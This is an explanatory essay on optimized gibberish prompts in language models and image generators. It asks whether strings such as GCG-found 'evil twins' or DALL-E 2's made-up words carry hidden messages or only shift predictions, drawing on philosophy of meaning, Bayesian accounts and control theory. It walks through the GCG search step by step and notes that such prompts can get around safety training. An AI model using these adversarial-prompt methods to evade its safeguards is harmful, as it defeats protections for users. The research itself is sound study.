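# Gibberish prompts in AI models: messages in a hidden language, or context that shifts predictions?

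## Optimized prompts, and what it would mean for them to be messages

An optimized prompt is text that an automatic search has assembled to make an AI model produce a chosen output. It usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took the English request "Describe the star formation process." and searched for another string that would get the same answers from a language model. They found "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" (in the original, three Cyrillic letters fill the gap before "cation"). The model responds to this string much as it does to the English request, and the match is closer than for a fluent English question on the same subject.

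They call such a string an evil twin. It is a twin because it does the same job as one particular natural prompt, and evil because nobody can read it. Other researchers call these strings autoprompts. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) consider them both a practical danger, since people can use them to get around a model's safety training, and a sign that nobody fully understands how language models process language.

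What the model does with the string is open to dispute. The string may carry a request in a form that people cannot read, which the model decodes. Or it may carry no request, and only put the model in a state where text about stars is most likely to come next. The difference is hard to state precisely, because an ordinary request also works by changing what is likely to come next.

### From prompt to output

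A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Melamed and colleagues worked with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama models, which has 32,000 tokens. The model receives "Bundcules", a word not in any dictionary, as a few fragments that each also appear in ordinary text.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole output *d*, made of tokens *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, after a prompt *p* is therefore a product:

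$$P(d \mid p) = P(d_1 \mid p)\times P(d_2 \mid p, d_1)\times \dots \times P(d_m \mid p, d_1,\dots,d_{m-1})$$

P(output | prompt), where the bar means "given", is a conditional distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible output, and changing the prompt changes these probabilities. This effect of earlier text on the probabilities of later text is called conditioning.

From the second factor onwards, the model also conditions on the beginning of its own output. Once a string gets the model to open with "Stars form when", those three words make further sentences about star formation likely almost regardless of what came before them, so the string needs to contribute much less to the rest of the output.

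A base model is trained only to predict text. After "Describe the star formation process." it may well continue with a second exam question, because sentences like that one appear in lists of exam questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable answers, which makes an answer the likely continuation. Both kinds compute the same sort of distribution, and both have optimized prompts. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran the search on 17 open models, some of each kind.

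### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

To call two prompts twins, one needs a measure of how far apart their output distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take the outputs that the model writes after the natural prompt *p\**. For each, subtract its log-probability after the other prompt *p* from its log-probability after *p\**. The average difference is the divergence:

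$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the model's typical answers to *p\** become less probable after *p*. Suppose a model could write only two things, a paragraph about stars and a soup recipe. It writes the paragraph with probability 0.9 after *p\** and 0.6 after *p*. With natural logarithms, the divergence from *p\** to *p* is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The divergence from *p* to *p\** is about 0.31, so the order of the prompts matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

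No one can average over every text a real model might write, so Melamed and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each natural prompt and averaged over those. They also noticed that the term log P(*d* | *p\**) is the same for every *p*, so the *p* with the lowest estimated divergence is the one that makes the 100 sampled outputs most probable. The quantity that the search minimizes therefore does not include the wording of the natural prompt, and if "stars" appears in the result, it got there through the sampled outputs.

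### How the search finds a string

With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, too many to try them all. The standard search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. According to the 2025 paper by Melamed and colleagues, GCG descends from HotFlip (2018), which altered characters to fool text classifiers, and AutoPrompt (2020), which looked for trigger words that improve a model's performance on a task. The target doesn't have to be harmful. Rakotonirina and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia, let a model continue them, and used a version of GCG to search for ten-token strings that would produce the same continuations.

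1. Start from some string of ten tokens.
2. Compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target text after the current string. A lower loss means a more probable target.
3. For each of the ten positions, shortlist the 256 tokens that look most promising as replacements. The gradient supplies this ranking. It estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood in that position.
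4. Draw 256 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each altered string, and record the actual loss.
5. Keep the altered string with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

Step 4 is needed because a gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The search tests at most 12,800 strings in 50 rounds. Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only the final strings that made the model reproduce the target word for word. One of these is "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry" followed by an opening quotation mark. The question mark stands for a character that is hard to print. Given this string, the model writes "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

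The length of the string is fixed in advance, so every slot ends up with a token, even if that token doesn't help the match. The search changes one token at a time without looking ahead, so it can get stuck, and Melamed and colleagues report that it found no close match for some prompts. They tried a cold start from arbitrary tokens and a warm start from GPT-4's guess at the prompt behind the sampled outputs, and the warm start did clearly better. A warm start already contains English words on the right subject, so English words in the result may be left over from it.

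The two groups also had different aims. A string optimized for a single sentence about a film only has to produce that sentence, while one optimized to match a hundred different answers to the same request has to keep all of them probable at once. The second kind of string is therefore the better place to look for anything resembling a request.

### The readings

On the conditioning reading, an optimized prompt only shifts the probabilities of what comes next. The search has found a combination of tokens that happens to push the model's scores in the right direction, and the string has no content for the model to recover.

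On the message reading, the string has content that the model recovers and can use. This view has two versions, which share little beyond that claim. On the private-code reading, the content is written in the model's own vocabulary, so "bundcules", say, might stand for something. On the noisy-language reading, the content is in fragments of ordinary language separated by filler. For example, "Produ" is the beginning of "produce" and "production", "of stars" is intact English, and "efect" is the Romanian word for "effect".

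An ordinary prompt such as "Describe the star formation process." also affects a model only through scores and probabilities, so the fact that a garbled string "only" changes the distribution is no argument against reading it as a message. A low KL divergence does not support that reading either, since it compares outputs and not how the model arrived at them. The dispute is about what happens between string and output. The model might form something like a representation of the request (this topic, this task) and write its answer from that, in which case it could use the same representation for other tasks. Or a few fragments might jointly raise the score of a suitable first word, which then makes the rest of the answer likely. The difference matters to the view that language models simulate text-producing processes, because it affects what such a string can be evidence of.

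### What a message needs

Philosophers distinguish causing a response from telling somebody something. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles, and nobody means anything by them. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted, because the conductor meant something by ringing. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural.

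Grice rejected one theory of the second kind that seems to fit optimized prompts well, namely that a sign means whatever it tends to bring about in its audience. People who see a man put on a tail coat will conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean this in the way a sentence could. By the same argument, a string that reliably brings about text on star formation does not mean "describe star formation" just because it has that effect.

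Grice proposed that someone means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience *by way of* the audience's recognizing that intention. One of his examples closely resembles prompt search. Grice imagines getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor goes after the money, and recognizing Grice's purpose plays no part in his leaving, as it would have if Grice had pointed to the door. Similarly, a researcher who runs GCG to get text about stars takes whatever string produces it, whether or not the model recognizes any intention. In another of Grice's examples, a man involuntarily blushes whenever he recognizes a special grunt as a signal to blush. Grice denied that the grunt means anything, because recognizing the intention has to give the audience a reason to respond, and here it only causes the response.

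Grice took "x meant something" to be roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x". By that standard, a freshly found optimized prompt means nothing, because nobody has meant anything by it. Two researchers could later agree to use "Produ bundcules" as code for "tell me about stars", and it would then have a meaning for them, but their agreement would not explain the model's behaviour. Grice did allow that the sender can be hard to identify. A red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, though it would be odd to say that the local authority meant this by the light's changing.

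Signalling games set weaker requirements for what counts as a message. Lewis, in *Convention*, started from coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. When a phone call drops, for example, one person should ring back and the other should wait, and it hardly matters which. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, use the story of Paul Revere to show how this extends to signals. The sexton can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, and hangs one lantern or two in the belfry. Revere sees only the lanterns and must prepare the right defence. "One if by land, two if by sea" works if both follow it, and so does the reverse. The lanterns' content comes entirely from the fit between the sexton's policy for hanging them and Revere's policy for responding. Franke points out in *Signal meaning* that when both parties reason their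 way to such a fit, the signal also meets Grice's definition.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, modelled signalling without reasoning. In one of his models, the sender has an urn for each state of the world, filled with balls for the possible signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls for the possible acts. Each draws at random from the relevant urn. When the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. In the simplest game, with two states, two signals and two acts, this procedure provably ends in a working signalling system with probability one. Skyrms concludes, against Grice, that all meaning is natural meaning and that convention is one variety of it. If he is right, a string can be a signal even if nobody means anything by it.

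Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities, again using Kullback-Leibler divergence. A signal can carry information about the state the sender saw and about the act the receiver will perform. An optimized prompt is bound to carry a lot of information about the act, because the search selected it for its effect on the output. But any string that affects the output carries such information too, so this notion is too broad to distinguish a message in a hidden language from context that shifts predictions.

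*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives a stricter one. In its terms, a signal has informational content whenever it shifts the probabilities of states of the world, even if the receiver always responds in the worst possible way. It has functional content only if selection or learning keeps the sender's and receiver's policies stable, and that content is the state of the world that helps keep them stable. A vervet monkey's alarm call means "snake" because running for the trees at that sound has benefited monkeys when there were snakes, even if most calls are false alarms.

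Prompt search adjusts the string while the model's weights stay frozen, so only one side learns. Scott-Phillips's *The evolution of communication* defines a signal as an action that causes a reaction, where both are designed for that purpose. If only one of them is, the result is a cue or coercion. By this definition from evolutionary biology, an optimized prompt would be coercion rather than communication, because the search designs the string to produce a reaction that was not designed for that string.

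This verdict is premature for strings that still contain ordinary words. Training shaped the model's response to "stars" using text by people who used the word to talk about stars. A leftover word can therefore get its content from human language, which is a stable signalling system. This gives the noisy-language reading a source for the content. The private-code reading lacks one, because a model that learned to predict human text never had a partner who wrote to it in code. Training might still have left the model with stable, structured responses to odd token combinations, but that vocabulary would have arisen by accident rather than by convention.

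Without a sender, an optimized prompt could still be a message in the limited sense that the model recovers something from it that the model can use in more than one way. Experiments can test whether this happens.

### Five tests

The readings imply different results in five kinds of experiment. In the last column, "keywords" are ordinary words in the string that name the subject.

| Test | Conditioning only | Private code | Noisy language | Could keywords pass? |
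|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content is usable in tasks the search did not target | No, except by luck | Yes | Yes, as far as the leftovers reach | Yes, if the task needs only the topic |
| Changing a part changes the output to match | No; the output breaks or drifts | Yes, for coded parts too | Yes, for ordinary words | Yes |
| The model can restate the string in plain words | No | Yes | Roughly | Roughly |
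| The string works on models trained differently | Only where the models share the relevant statistics | No, unless the models share the code | Yes | Yes |
| The string works with leftover ordinary words removed | Possibly | Yes | No | No |

The first test comes closest to what people usually mean by understanding a request. Someone who understands "Describe the star formation process." can also translate it, or judge whether a given paragraph answers it. The search did not optimize for these other tasks, so success at them would need an explanation. But the test can easily be too lenient. A model that picks up only "stars" will do well on any question about the general topic, so the new task has to depend on something that a list of topics leaves out, such as a number, a negation, or who did what to whom.

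Lepore and Stone discuss a weakness in Lewis's account that bears on what happens when part of a prompt is changed. "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" suit the same occasions and call for the same response, so expectations about use alone cannot distinguish their meanings. Lewis's answer was that the parts of sentences contribute systematically to many other sentences, which determines their meanings. If "bundcules" meant something, it ought to make a similar contribution in other strings. Ordinary words can do this inside gibberish. In one string from Rakotonirina and colleagues, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the model's output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. It is harder to interpret cases where a part fails to contribute in this way. According to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), receivers in the standard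 models do not interpret a message part by part even when the sender composes it that way, and when they lose the information from one part, they lose the rest too. These are still working signalling systems, so an optimized prompt could be a message as a whole even if changing any one part stopped it from working.

Asking a model to restate the string can also give misleading results. The model must restate the string before it answers, or it can infer the request from its own answer, much as GPT-4 did when Melamed and colleagues showed it 100 outputs and asked what prompt might have produced them. Base models are poorly suited to this test because they have not been trained to follow instructions. A model may also use information that it cannot report, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success, but a success may just be a good guess from the words "of stars".

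Transfer, meaning that a string also works on a model other than the one used to find it, is the strongest evidence against a private code, provided the models really are different. Vicuna, on which Melamed and colleagues found many of their strings, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so a string that works on both is weaker evidence. Even unrelated models learn from much the same internet text, and a quirk of that text could make a meaningless string work on several of them.

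Removing the leftover words is the only test that directly compares the two versions of the message reading. The reverse test removes the filler and keeps the ordinary words. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) comes close to this. It starts from prompts made of worked examples and deletes tokens until the text is no longer natural language. The pruned prompts match the performance of earlier optimization methods across various tasks and models. Because the method only deletes tokens, any content left in the prompts is ordinary language, though a reader who didn't know how they were made might take them for code.

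It can be hard to decide which parts of an optimized prompt count as ordinary words. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search by Melamed and colleagues returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". An English reader would keep "aerate soil" and perhaps "ways" and dismiss the rest as noise, including "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess at the prompt, made from the same kind of outputs, omitted the number.

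The same string shows how the noisy-language reading differs from the conditioning reading. The difference is otherwise hard to state, because a single word like "soil" can make text about soil more probable without the model recovering any request. But a request has structure that a topic lacks. If replacing "két" with "három", the Hungarian for "three", got the model to list three ways to aerate soil, the string would be working as a sentence does, at least in that respect, without any private code.

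## Theory: why a search for effective prompts returns gibberish

Prompt search can produce strings like "Produ bundcules" even if the model has no hidden language, because readable text makes up a tiny part of what the search can choose from and nothing in the usual search favours it. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024), a paper on finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, gives this explanation for the gibberish that unconstrained search returns.

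### Counting strings

A model's own probabilities give a rough estimate of how many of the 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings are fluent. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found that the average negative log-probability per token under a Llama 2 model was 4.1 for natural prompts and 11.6 for random tokens. An average of 4.1 corresponds to about 60 equally likely choices at each position (e⁴·¹ ≈ 60), which gives about 60¹⁰, or 10¹⁸, fluent strings of ten tokens, or one string in 10²⁷. The estimate is crude, partly because the natural prompts all had the form "Repeat this sentence:" plus a sentence, but an error of a factor of a million would not affect the argument.

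Suppose that one unreadable string in 10²⁰ gets the model to produce some target text. Then 10²⁵ unreadable strings would work, ten million times the number of fluent strings on all subjects. A search that accepts any string that works would almost certainly end on an unreadable one, even if a fluent string on the right subject were much more likely to work.

The figure of one in 10²⁰ is invented, and nobody can measure the real one. The argument holds only if effective strings are reasonably common outside fluent text, and there is some evidence that they are. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on classification prompts, in which a text is followed by a "separator" such as "Answer:" and the model supplies a label such as "positive". The study replaced the separator with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Across nine tasks and eight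 models, a random separator had on average a better than 40% chance of beating the human-written one.

It is easy for a string to work as a separator, though, because the text to be classified appears intact before it and a worked example shows the model the format. Strings that produce one particular sentence must be far rarer. According to Cherepanova and Zou, a chat model given random tokens typically replies that the question makes no sense. Their search nevertheless found 20-token strings that produced the exact target for 66% of Wikipedia sentences on Vicuna-7B and 40% on Llama 2 7B.

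### The factor that the search leaves out

The search looks for the prompt that makes the answer most probable. Which prompt most probably came before the answer is a different question, and Bayes' rule shows how the two are related:

$$P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})\times P(\text{prompt})$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the answer held fixed. P(prompt), which statisticians call the prior, is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. The usual search leaves it out. Here are two invented ten-token prompts for the same answer, with natural logarithms:

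| | log P(answer given prompt) | log P(prompt) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural prompt | −6 | −40 | −46 |
| Gibberish | −3 | −110 | −113 |

The gibberish prompt makes the answer about 20 times more probable than the natural prompt does, so it leads by 3 in the first column. But the natural prompt leads by 67 in the sum, which makes it about 10²⁹ times more probable as the text that preceded the answer.

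The prior column is realistic. It averages 4 per token for the natural prompt and 11 for the gibberish, and the optimized prompts in Cherepanova and Zou's experiments averaged 11.7. Those optimized prompts were about as improbable as random tokens, as one would expect if the search does not reward plausible prompts.

The first column is less certain. On Llama 2 7B, successful optimized prompts made Wikipedia sentences more probable than the plain instruction to repeat them did, with an average negative log-probability per target token of 0.60 against 1.9. On Vicuna-7B the plain instruction did better, at 0.09 against 0.26, yet the search still returned gibberish. Some of these instructions were probably too long to fit in the search's 20 tokens. Still, the Vicuna result suggests that the missing prior doesn't fully explain the gibberish, since a readable prompt can score better on the measure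 the search optimizes and the search can fail to find it.

### Putting the prior back

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BAYESPROMPT*, tested the argument by adding log P(prompt) to the objective. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on trivia questions, and then tried to find a question for each of 371 answers. They ran GCG with and without the extra term, along with PEZ, a gradient method that adjusts continuous vectors and maps them to the nearest tokens. Their own method draws samples from P(prompt | answer) instead of climbing towards a maximum:

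1. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on text in reverse order, writes a first question backwards from the answer.
2. The program proposes a small edit, which replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two. Any new token comes from a language model's predictions, so it tends to fit its neighbours.
3. The program compares P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt) before and after the edit, with a correction for how easily it could have proposed the reverse edit. It accepts an improvement, and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, with a probability that falls as the loss grows.
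4. It repeats this many times and keeps the last question.

A language model then judged which method's question would most naturally lead to the answer. It chose the question from the sampler 329 times, from PEZ 23 times, from plain GCG 13 times and from GCG with the prior 6 times. Its instructions were to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so it was unlikely to choose gibberish.

Readable questions also sometimes failed to produce the target answer. When the target was "Houston, Texas", the original question was where a game between Baylor and Vanderbilt was being played. The sampler produced a question about a crowd at a park, and the model answered "the park's central grassy area". Plain GCG found a jumble of fragments in several scripts that did make the model answer "Houston, Texas".

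The six wins for GCG with the prior are more surprising than the 329 for the sampler. When GCG started from random tokens, it still produced strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" (for Roger Federer), even though its objective now penalized such strings. Overall, its strings made the answers about as probable as the original questions did, but were much less fluent. The original questions therefore scored better on the combined objective, yet the search found nothing close to them.

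When the same search started from the reverse model's question, the fluency of its results overlapped substantially with that of real questions, though the answers became somewhat less probable. The sampler always had this starting point, but the judge compared it with searches that started from random tokens. The score of 329 to 6 therefore reflects the starting point as well as the method.

GCG changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to turn ten fragments into a question. That takes several changes that help only in combination. One English word among nine fragments hardly makes the string more plausible, and it may make the answer less probable.

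Other attempts to get readable prompts are consistent with this. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for text that activates features inside a model. Adding a fluency term to GCG did not significantly change how interpretable human raters found the results, but using a different search procedure did. *Fluent dreaming for language models* gets more readable text by keeping a population of candidates and using a range of fluency weights. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) adds random noise to the search, and its fluency constraint made the prompts more probable as text and improved task accuracy. Melamed and colleagues also tried a fluency penalty on evil twins. Gibberish thus results partly from the particular algorithms used, and a better search with a prior will often return something closer to English.

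This argument shows only that an unreadable result is not evidence of a private code, because a search without a prior would return unreadable strings whether or not a code existed. It doesn't count against a code, since a message written in one would also have a very low P(prompt), and the search could still find it.

### Prompts as evidence about a document

An improbable string can still have a definite effect on a model's predictions. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens when the prompt is made of worked examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

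In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as "biography", which governs how its text unfolds. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\times P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The Einstein prompt is unnatural, because a real biography goes from name to nationality to occupation and hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the comparison between two concepts depends only on the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under them, each multiplied by how common the concept is. If the prompt is improbable under every concept, most of that improbability cancels.

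The same reasoning applies to gibberish. Suppose a garbled string has a log-probability of −110 in an astronomy text and −118 in a cookbook. If the two kinds of document are equally common, the string is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to have come from an astronomy text as from a cookbook. These odds depend only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so they hold even though −110 is too low for the string to be a plausible prompt.

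This theory explains how gibberish could act as context that shifts predictions, but it does not rule out that the gibberish carries a message. It does not specify how narrow the inferred concepts are. If the model infers only "astronomy", it has picked up just a topic, but inferring "a request to describe how stars form" would be much the same as recovering the request.

The proof also does not cover optimized prompts. Xie and colleagues showed that the inference succeeds with enough examples if the evidence in each example outweighs the error from the unnatural joins between them. They assumed a model that fits its training distribution exactly, examples that come from the concept, and separators that do not mislead. Human text contains very little that resembles "Produ bundcules", so the probabilities a model learns from human text may not reflect any sensible inference when it is given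 such a prompt.

### The best prompt can be odd even for a perfect predictor

Some of the strangeness would remain even with a perfect model and a perfect search. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied predictors of coin flips, for which they could calculate ideal Bayesian predictions and try every possible prompt. In one case, half the training sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 70%. They looked for a prompt that would make the predictor predict flips as if they came from the 70% coin.

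The best prompt for distinguishing the 70% coin from the 20% coin is all heads, rather than a sequence with 70% heads. Ten heads favour the 70% coin by about 276,000 to 1, while seven heads and three tails favour it by about 340 to 1. Yet the 70% coin itself produces ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time. The best prompt exaggerates what distinguishes the task from the alternative, so it makes sense only to someone who knows what the alternative was, and nobody knows the full set of alternatives for a language model.

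Wenliang and colleagues also found many prompts that were almost as good as the best one, so the top-scoring prompt often changed with the sample of data used to score them. In a test with film reviews and real language models, they needed about 1,700 reviews to identify the best prompt from a list half of the time. This is a reason not to read much into the particular tokens a search returns, since another sample of outputs might have led to different ones. However, the coin example explains exaggerated prompts better than it explains broken words in four languages, because a row of heads is still an orderly sequence.

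*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect that Bayesian inference does not explain. The study optimized "soft" prefixes, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. Six such vectors steered a coin-flip predictor better than the best six real tokens. Soft prefixes even made untrained networks predict well. Those networks had learned nothing about coins that a prompt could be evidence for, so the vectors must work by pushing the network's internal activity directly into a useful state. Strings of real tokens give a search much less freedom, but odd combinations of them might do something similar on a smaller scale, in which case an optimized prompt could work without being a message or evidence about a document.

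Researchers also disagree about how Bayesian in-context learning is on ordinary data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients' results in a drug trial. If a Bayesian predictor generates results for more patients and then conditions on them, its predictions should stay the same on average, because the generated results add no new information. In some settings the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

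Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that such failures are a matter of degree and can be measured by how much prediction error they add. The predictions they tested were closer to the Bayesian answer than to simple observed frequencies. *Position* (2026), an overview of this work, concludes that models may be Bayesian in some conditions and not in others. All these tests used orderly data. If the Bayesian account is only approximate there, it can be at most a rough guide to how models respond to gibberish.

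### What short prompts can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, to examine which outputs a prompt can produce. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed in front, would make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model already rated most probable. When they drew targets from the model's whole probability ranking, with every rank equally likely, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable with four prompt tokens or fewer.

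These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. As *When control meets large language models* (2026) points out, upper bounds have to come from theory. Bhargava and colleagues proved one for a single attention layer, the component in which information passes between tokens. With *k* prompt tokens, a desired output is out of reach if

$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\,\gamma$$

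Here *Y*⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the fixed text and points away from the desired output, and γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the input vectors. Each additional prompt token can cancel a bit more of the unwanted part. A full model has many such layers with other components in between, so the theorem does not show which texts the model can produce.

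Prompts that produce a whole sentence are harder to find than prompts that produce a single token. With 20-token prompts, Cherepanova and Zou got the exact target text in 91% of cases on Vicuna and 71% on Llama 2 7B when the target had at most ten tokens. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the success rates fell below 20% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 2 7B. When the targets were random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. A short string can therefore redirect a model effectively, but mostly towards text that the model would readily produce anyway.

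A clear request is not always an efficient way to get a particular output from a model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. Even a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. These results are not directly comparable to results for specific tokens, because formality is a different kind of target. But they make it less puzzling that an unreadable string sometimes works better than a clear request.

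### How much ten tokens can carry

The size of the vocabulary limits how much information a prompt can contain. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. Ten tokens can therefore carry at most about 150 bits. Natural prompts carry 4.1 nats per token, or about 5.9 bits, so ten tokens of fluent text carry about 59 bits. A perfectly efficient code could carry about two and a half times as much.

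An optimized prompt will not come close to this maximum if many strings produce the same target. If one string in 10²⁰ produces it, learning that a particular string does so narrows the possibilities by only log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits. The counting argument therefore weakens the case for a dense private code, because the more strings fit a target, the less any one of them has to specify.

A 20-token prompt can carry up to 300 bits, and an ordinary 22-token sentence needs only about 130 at the natural-prompt rate, so lack of room does not explain why long targets fail. Twenty random tokens would need all 300 bits, so every possible prompt would have to produce a different target. The prompts that work can be much less specific because the model supplies most of the text. This agrees with Genewein and colleagues' analysis, in which a prompt can select a task that training covered but cannot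 teach an ideal predictor a substantially new one.

A request like "Describe the star formation process." fits easily into 150 bits, so capacity does not rule out a message. Experiments are needed to measure how much of that capacity a model can use, including experiments on learned compression, where models are trained to read shortened prompts.

Theory also doesn't establish what the model does with the string, because a search would return gibberish whether the model infers a request from it, picks up a topic, or is pushed into a useful state by a chance combination of fragments.

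Transfer between models is even harder to explain. If one string in 10²⁰ works on each of two models, and the models' quirks are unrelated, a string found on one has a one in 10²⁰ chance of working on the other. Some evil twins transfer, so the sets of working strings must overlap far more than they would by chance. Either leftover words or shared quirks of the training text could produce that overlap, and theory does not establish which one does.

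## Case reports: made-up words in image generators

The idea that an AI model might have a secret vocabulary became widely known in 2022 through DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turns written prompts into pictures. When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually produced garbled lettering. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that this lettering was less random than it looked. They could only send prompts and look at the results, so they took their gibberish strings from the pictures rather than running an automatic search.

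Daras and Dimakis asked DALL-E 2 for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the made-up words in the image as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced dishes of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. When they repeated the farmer prompt, they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". About half the images from that phrase showed bugs or other pests, and most of the rest showed other animals.

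They then put the strings into longer prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds eating bugs in some of the images. When they asked for the bird string as a cartoon or a painting, they usually got a bird in that style and sometimes a flying insect. They concluded that "something that flies" stayed the same across styles.

The combined prompt is a weak test of whether the made-up words form a language, because a model that picked up only "bird", "bug" and the English word "eating" would probably draw the same scene. Swapping the two strings would have been more informative, since pictures of bugs eating birds are unusual, but Daras and Dimakis do not report trying this. DALL-E 2 might well have failed that test even with English words, because the AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) noted at the time that it could associate concepts but could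 not reliably represent relations between them.

### How the examples were chosen

Daras and Dimakis claim both that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" reliably produces birds and that the string already meant birds when DALL-E 2 drew it in the farmers' subtitles. There is very little evidence for the second claim. The farmer prompt mentions vegetables but not birds, so they suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their crops. A similar story would have worked equally well if the string had produced rain or tractors.

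Daras and Dimakis openly described how much they selected their examples. They tried various prompts, picked out parts of the lettering, and found that some of it produced unrelated pictures when they fed it back. They wrote that robust strings are hard to find. Copying the lettering also took some judgement. In another example, two whales talk about food, and the subtitle produced pictures of seafood. That subtitle is "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea." in the paper and "Wa ch zod rea." on their web page about the work.

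Felton (2022) reported in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried to repeat the whale example. His first few pictures had no readable lettering, and a later one read "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He thought Daras had been lucky. Hilton also found that the meanings shifted. According to Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, adding "3D render" to a string associated with bugs produced sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was chance, but he conceded that the bird string returned birds every time, "so there's for sure something to this".

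"Evve waeles" suggests a simple reason why using the lettering as a prompt sometimes produces images of the original topic. If DALL-E 2 draws a misspelled version of a word in the prompt, feeding the lettering back amounts to entering the same prompt with a typo. *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes the same kind of misspelling. A request for a list of common mammals produced labels such as "Commmals" and "Almals".

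In the blogger's other tests, three strings from a picture of Lucky Charms, a breakfast cereal with marshmallows, mostly produced food, often in bowls. But "cnlomeno", the label under a snail in the mammal picture, also produced food in bowls, along with some grand architecture, so DALL-E 2 may just have often produced food in response to gibberish. "Wltlttf", a string from an unrelated program for naming paint colours, also produced a crisp and consistent set of pictures. The blogger concluded on AI Weirdness that clear pictures alone do not distinguish DALL-E 2's lettering from random text, but still guessed that the lettering was not random.

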